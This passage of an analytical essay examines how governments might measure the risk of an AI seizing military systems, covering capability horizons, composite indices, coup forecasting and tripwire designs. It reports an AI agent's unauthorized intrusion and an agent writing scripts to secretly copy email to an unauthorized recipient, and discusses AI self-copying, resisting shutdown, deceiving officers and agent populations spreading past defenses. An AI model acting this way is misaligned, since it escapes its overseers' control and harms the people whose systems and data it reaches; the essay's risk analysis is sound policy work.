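The cases undermine the assumption that an AI can use only the systems its developers connected it to. An analyst scoring a force's integration should therefore count both the weapons that a command system openly directs and those an intruder could reach through a supplier or an administrator's account. Two armies with the same official network diagram could then get very different scores.

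In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Among its reasons were that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing identity checks. Agents have since completed much longer tasks, which weakens the first reason. But the report also argued that loss of control would require an AI to combine many abilities over a long period in the real world, and no incident in 2026 came close to that.

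*AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an October article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, takes a similar position. It argues that one intrusion is far from lasting control over resources, but that the February judgment reflected the situation at the time and needs to be reassessed as evidence arrives.

Part of the disagreement over the July incident is about what counts as a "loss of control". The incident doesn't meet the February report's definition, because OpenAI regained control. It better fits the UN panel's definition, which covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on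 AI, 2026) adds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. It gives no probability that they will fail.

On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions had caused the behavior. If so, a military that trained its AI to reject enemy commands might face a similar problem.

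### How uncertain the capability estimate is

A threshold that depends on AI capability can only be as accurate as the measurement of that capability. One of the best-known measures is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model is expected to complete half the time. It does not measure how long an AI can act on its own. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours.

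Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, because too few are long enough to test the best models properly. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

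METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Using figures from the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the February report. A ministry that set its threshold in February could therefore already be well behind.

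These horizons come mostly from software work, which is only part of what a takeover would require. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons differ by several orders of magnitude between domains. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. That model is more than a year old, but the gap shows that a software horizon is not a sound basis for estimating how soon an AI could repair drones.

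Models also do worse when success is harder to define. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own office work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. A takeover would involve a lot of this kind of messy work, including dealing with generals and suppliers, who are less predictable than test questions.

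Other errors lead to underestimates of AI capability. Some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, so a ministry that relies on public scores may be months behind. AI may also be speeding up its own development. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's recent investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

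In the invented example, this much uncertainty could change the policy. An analyst who puts the chance of very capable AI at 0.02 would allow automation up to 0.71, while one who puts it at 0.1 would find no level acceptable. METR's and AISI's results don't show which analyst is right, because neither organisation measures whether an AI could take over a country.

### Writing the threshold down

A government should state the capability it has assumed, the date, and the events that would trigger a revision. Here is an invented example:

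- **Limit:** No single AI system may be able to direct more than 50 armed machines that could reach the capital within six hours.
- **Capability assumed:** AI agents can break into company networks without help and complete software tasks that take an expert up to three weeks. They cannot run a military supply chain, and they persuade officers no better than a skilled person could.
- **Date:** The limit takes effect on December 1, 2026, and expires after six months.
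- **Triggers:** The ministry reviews the limit within two weeks if an AI agent enters a military network without permission, if agents defeat a test network that has human defenders, or if models solve every task in a test behind the assumption.

The example assumes a three-week horizon, although the reported horizon is about one week, because AI will improve before the limit expires. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. A saturated test triggers a review because it no longer provides an upper bound on what the models can do. AISI's network and METR's older tasks both became saturated within the year.

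A fixed review date alone would not be enough. OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was at the Critical level to confirming it, and AISI's prediction for its hardest network proved wrong the first time it used the network. Engadget reports that, after that result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests tracking whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software that helps them act, and these abilities could also serve as triggers.

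Somebody also has to check whether a trigger event has occurred. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading METR's report on the company, Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably crossed it. METR staff needed months of privileged access to produce that report, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings most important for judging the risk. A ministry that relied on company announcements for its triggers might learn of a change too late, so it would need its own evaluators or a legal right to evaluation results.

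Automation also takes longer to reverse than a capability estimate takes to change. If an army dismisses its drone operators and mechanics, it may need two years to recruit and train new ones. At a four-month doubling time, AI time horizons would grow 64-fold over those two years, and nobody can forecast that far ahead with confidence. A ministry that kept a trained reserve able to return to work within weeks would only need a threshold that allowed for a few months of AI progress.

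## Whether a single number can be tested and what it would mean

A government that writes a danger threshold into policy needs some evidence that the number behind it predicts danger. No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can run the obvious test, which is to check whether forces with high scores have suffered more takeovers than forces with low ones.

Trying to produce the missing evidence could be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect ways of gathering evidence about AI risk typically require building powerful AI, which increases the risk if it exists. For example, a ministry could automate one brigade, give an AI access to it and observe what happened, but it would learn the most if it lost the brigade.

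It is also unclear what the number would predict. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws on a 1981 definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. Force A's index of 0.68 includes none of these. It would be the same whether an official was worried about a three-day coup in one country or permanent rule over the world.

Political scientists have built comparable numbers for national power and for the risk of coups, and they have past cases to check them against.

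### An index of national power

J. David Singer created the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects historical data on wars. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online chapter on conflict research, it is the most commonly used measure of national power. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. For each one, the analyst works out a country's share of the world total, then averages the six shares:

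CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

This is an equally weighted mean, the same rule that gives Force A 0.68. In 2007, China scored 0.199, the United States 0.142, Japan 0.043 and Russia 0.039. Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and Japan had none, but the six components don't include nuclear weapons.

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested how well the capability ratio, the standard comparison of two states' power, predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. The ratio was barely better than random guessing.

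Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. They entered the six components separately, rather than averaging them, into an ensemble of statistical models trained on the results of past disputes. The score is the probability that country A would win if it fought country B. It predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. When they substituted it for the standard measure in 18 earlier studies, the studies' models usually fitted the data better.

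A tenfold improvement can still be small if the starting point is close to zero. If the old ratio removed 1 percent of a guesser's error, for example, a tenfold improvement would remove only 10 percent. But the result shows that the rule for combining the data was a large part of the problem, since the data hadn't changed. An equally weighted index of military automation might predict just as poorly, and analysts couldn't discover or fix this without past takeovers to learn from.

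*The Balance of Power and War* finds that measures of power are all strongly correlated, so replacing one with another is unlikely to make much difference to most research. This is compatible with Carroll and Kenkel's result, because two measures can rank most countries similarly and still give different predictions about who would win a particular dispute.

The chapter also shows that a conclusion can easily depend on the design of a test. Using data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, it first tests which country starts a confrontation, and finds that the more powerful one is more likely to. It then tests whether the pair fought, regardless of who started it, and finds that a bigger imbalance of power goes with less fighting. The first result supports the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace, while the second supports a rival theory. The results could both be true because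 the tests address different questions, but a researcher who ran only one test would have found support for only one of the theories.

In both tests, power made little practical difference. In the first, the chapter's figures imply that a country ten times as powerful as its rival had about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than a country equal in power to its rival. Being neighbors multiplied the odds by about 23. Location might also matter more than the index for armed robots.

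Learned rules can also appear more accurate than they are. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* re-examined four papers in which machine learning seemed to predict civil wars better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. All four had data leakage, meaning that training used information from the test data. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. After the errors were corrected, machine learning did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

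Leakage could affect a takeover index even without machine learning. If analysts raise a force's scores after hearing that hackers have captured some of its drones, the index will appear to have predicted the capture. They can prevent this by publishing the scores before such events occur.

### Forecasting coups

Coups are a closer comparison because they involve a small group seizing power with a military force. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes models that four master's students tested on 1980–2024 data from 150 countries. The project was not peer-reviewed, and it reports individual successes and failures but no overall accuracy rate.

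One of the models compares each country with similar past cases. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten closest matches were countries that later had coups, so the model gave it a high probability of a coup, and one followed. The models missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings two years later. The students explain that the models use structural conditions, such as the military's influence in government, and so can't detect a crisis driven by political rhetoric.

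Haiti shows how much depends on the way analysts read a score. In 2024 its predicted probability was only about 0.3, but this was unusually high for Haiti. The students measured how unusual with a z-score:

z = (current risk − country's average risk) / standard deviation of its risk

Haiti's z-score was 1.57, and the students report that a coup occurred weeks later. They conclude that the z-score revealed a risk that the raw probability had missed. But if a country's risk followed a bell curve around its average, its z-score would exceed 1.57 in about 6 percent of years. Across 150 countries, that would be about nine alarms a year, and one success does not show how many of them would be false.

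Even an overall accuracy rate could mislead, because coups are rare. Suppose four of the 150 countries have a coup in a given year. A model that always predicts "no coup" is right 97 percent of the time but useless. A model that flags 20 countries and catches three of the four coups is right only 88 percent of the time, but a diplomat could use it to decide which countries to watch. Anyone testing a danger index should therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately.

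The students found that stronger judicial constraints on a government went with a higher risk of coups, although most people would have expected courts to protect against coups. They suggest that rulers may use the courts as a weapon, but the pattern could also be a quirk of the data. Someone who sets an index's weights by judgment could similarly count some kind of automation as dangerous when it mainly helps defenders, and would have no record of takeovers to check the weights against.

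More data would not necessarily help predict a first AI takeover. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* used two decades of detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors for each year. The models reliably identified places where violence was already persistent, but they were poor at predicting new outbreaks. A first AI takeover would be like a new outbreak, because no place would have a history of earlier AI takeovers.

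### Numbers for ranks

An index also has to measure something consistently, which is difficult when its data are ranks. Suppose an analyst sorts drones into three levels of autonomy:

- Level 1: a person steers the drone to the target.
- Level 2: a person picks the target and the drone finishes the attack.
- Level 3: the drone picks the target.

All of Army X's drones are at level 2. In Army Y, 60 percent are at level 1 and 40 percent are at level 3. Each army's average depends on the numbers the analyst assigns to the levels.

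| Numbers for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Army X | Army Y | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Army X |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | Army Y |

Both sets of numbers put the levels in the right order, and the order is all the analyst knows. To use an average, the analyst would also need to know how the gap between levels 2 and 3 compares with the gap between levels 1 and 2. The median avoids this problem, but it would put Army Y at level 1 and hide the drones that pick their own targets. Reporting the share at each level is safer because it shows that Army X has no drones at level 3, while Army Y has 40 percent of its drones there.

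The scores for Forces A and B avoid some of this trouble because they are shares of a function. Human control is the hardest to express as a share, so an analyst would probably rate it as strong, moderate or weak, then turn these words into numbers such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The resulting average would look as precise as one computed from real shares.

### One change that counts twice

Suppose a software update lets Force B's drones choose their own targets in another fifth of its attacks, raising its autonomy score from 0.5 to 0.7. If the analyst reasons that no person can refuse these strikes because no person chose them, the score for absence of human control also rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The equally weighted index then rises from 0.50 to 0.58 because it counts the same change twice. Counting the change once would have raised the index only to 0.54.

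Counting both would be justified if the update had caused two changes. Officers who can still watch each attack and call the drone back have lost only the choice of target. If the update also removes the recall button, they have lost the power to stop the strike as well. Analysts can tell the two cases apart by scoring control from its own evidence, such as a drill in which officers try to stop an attack under way.

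An index can also fall while the danger grows. Suppose Force A hires factory workers, which lowers its production score from 0.7 to 0.3. It also dismisses the last officers who could stop its weapons, which raises its score for absence of human control from 0.8 to 1. The index falls from 0.68 to 0.64, but the lowest of the three measures that matter most in a coup rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

### When the score has consequences

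If a score of 0.6 triggers a review, a ministry has a reason to stay below 0.6. Force A could add a screen on which an officer must press "approve" before each strike, and record the officer as having chosen the target. If it did this for enough attacks to cut its autonomy score from 0.9 to 0.4, the index would fall from 0.68 to 0.58 and the force would escape review, even if officers were approving a target every two seconds.

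Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The ministry could make its forces look less automated without lying. It could move a robotic munitions plant to a civilian contractor, so that the plant no longer counted as military, or schedule inspections for weeks when extra mechanics were on duty. A ministry that wanted money for modernisation might instead exaggerate how automated its forces were.

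Some measures are harder to game than others. Approval records are easy to produce, but officers can do well in an unannounced reliance drill only by noticing the false targets. Outside auditors could choose the date and the targets, and they would again need data that the AI does not handle.

### The more modest claim

Defenders of an index can accept most of these criticisms and reply that it was never a probability. They can say it only tracks whether a force is becoming more automated and helps officials decide where to look. LSE similarly describes the coup models as "a screening tool rather than a forecast". An official who can't inspect forty units a year needs some way to choose which ones to visit, and a crude index may be better than guessing.

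This claim is easier to defend, but it still needs a fixed rule for combining the measures, and analysts who change the weights or definitions have to recompute the earlier years. A higher score on each measure also has to correspond to a higher risk of takeover. If automating a function made takeover harder, a higher score for it would raise the index even though the risk had fallen.

The analysts should also say in advance what would lower the score. They could announce, for example, that the score for absence of human control will fall by 0.2 if officers reject at least nine in ten false targets in unannounced drills. If the officers succeed and the score stays the same, outsiders will know the analysts broke their own rule. IMD's AI Safety Clock has no such rule.

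A ministry could also test whether an index identifies the units that are easiest to take over. Suppose the ministry uses the index to score 20 drone units and flags the five that score highest. A team of friendly hackers who haven't seen the scores then tries to take control of all 20. If they capture three of the five flagged units and three of the other fifteen, the success rates are 60 and 20 percent. That would be encouraging, but flagging five units at random would do at least as well about 13 percent of the time, so the ministry would want to repeat the test.

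Success in this test would mean that the index could identify units that human hackers can capture. An AI might use other methods, such as deceiving the officers, so the test would have to include those methods before anyone relied on the index to identify units vulnerable to them.

### Profiles and tripwires

An analyst can also avoid using a single number. The table shows the results of some alternatives for the two invented forces, using invented rules and cut-offs.

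| Method | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted index, for comparison | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Profile: lowest score for command / lowest score for upkeep | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Coup tripwire: autonomy, absence of human control and integration all at least 0.7 | Triggered | Not triggered |
| Long-war tripwire: all five measures at least 0.4 | Not triggered | Triggered |
| Replacement ratio: machines gained for each one lost, without people | 0.21 | 0.75 |

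A profile keeps the scores separate, and the fullest version lists all five. It leaves Forces A and B unranked, because A scores higher on four measures and B on the fifth.

Five numbers can be hard to take in, so an analyst might group them. *Integrated Ecosystem Assessments*, on ocean management, describes a method in which experts first screen the threats to an ecosystem, then study those that pose at least a moderate risk. For each species or indicator that needs further study, they produce two scores, one for its chance of being exposed to harm and one for its ability to recover.

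The profile in the table similarly divides the force into "command", which covers autonomy, absence of human control and integration, and "upkeep", which covers production and sustainment. Unlike the single index, the two scores show that Force A is the greater concern in a coup and Force B in a long war.

A profile leaves officials to weigh the scores privately. Supporters of an index want to solve this problem by publishing the weights, while tripwires address it by fixing the response in advance. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* recommends risk thresholds that trigger timely and effective regulatory responses, and a tripwire on a combination of measures is one way to set them.

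Wildlife managers already use indicators with thresholds for action, and their experience suggests which measures to choose. *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* explains that population size is a common indicator, but surveys may not detect a problem until long after it began, and a decline seldom shows what would help. The US National Academies therefore advocate earlier signs, such as more deaths or fewer births. For an army, the number of autonomous weapons is like population size. A fall in the share of false targets that officers reject could give an earlier warning and would also show the ministry what to fix.

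A weakness of tripwires is that a small difference in one score can decide whether they trigger. Force A triggers the coup tripwire with a score of 0.8 for absence of human control, but in the earlier example analysts could defend any score from 0.3 to 0.9. A score of 0.69 would not trigger it, and a ministry could aim for exactly that. Tripwires also miss any dangerous combination that their designers didn't think of.

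Lower cut-offs catch more real dangers and raise more false alarms. LSE notes that the right balance depends on the cost of each kind of error. If an official had a reliable probability, the standard rule would be to act when it exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a needless review, the official should order a review once the probability of danger reaches 1 percent. The automation scores are not probabilities, so the official can't apply this rule to them directly. But the rule does suggest setting low cut-offs for less disruptive responses, such as an inspection, and higher ones for more disruptive responses, such as grounding a fleet.

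### Indicators from a theory

Another approach starts with a model of how the danger would develop and measures the quantities that matter in that model. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere propose assessing AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology, the mathematical study of how populations and ecosystems change (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, *The Ecology of AI Risk*, npj Complexity, 2026). They derive three indicators from population and ecosystem models to illustrate the method.

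The attraction of this approach is that the theory supplies the rule for combining measures, so nobody has to choose weights. A simple invented example treats a force's machines as a population. Let R₀ be the number of new machines that enter service for each one lost while people are working. Without people, the number becomes:

R = R₀ × production score × sustainment score

The production score stands for the share of machines that the factories would still build, and the sustainment score for the share of those that would still reach their units. Without people, the force grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A danger index has no such natural threshold. With R₀ at 3, R is 3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21 for Force A and 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for Force B. Both forces would shrink, but Force A would shrink much faster.

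The result depends on the model's assumptions. Multiplying assumes that half of what Force B's factories build gets lost on the way. If the real limit is the number of trucks, and half the trucks could carry everything that half the factories produce, R is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, and Force B would grow. Force A would still shrink, with an R of 0.3. The analyst again has to choose between multiplying scores and taking the lowest, but here a ministry could find out which is right by studying its own supply lines.

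Any single model also omits some relevant factors. This one leaves out autonomy, human control and integration, so it would give the same result for a force that an AI could seize in a minute and for one that it could never reach.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a simple ecological model of a population of AI agents, which grows by carrying out cyber tasks and loses members to the defenses around it. If the agents work separately, growth depends on whether each agent's capability is above a threshold. If they collaborate, a larger population can do more useful computing work on each task and is more likely to succeed, so there is a critical size above which the population grows rapidly.

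The paper offers this as a framework for discussion and does not claim precise predictions. The framework would not distinguish between Forces A and B unless one had better-defended computers, because none of its quantities describes an army. It does suggest measuring the number of agents able to work together, which all five automation measures omit. Testing one agent at a time could miss the danger from a group that is already large enough to grow, since each agent might be too weak to spread alone.
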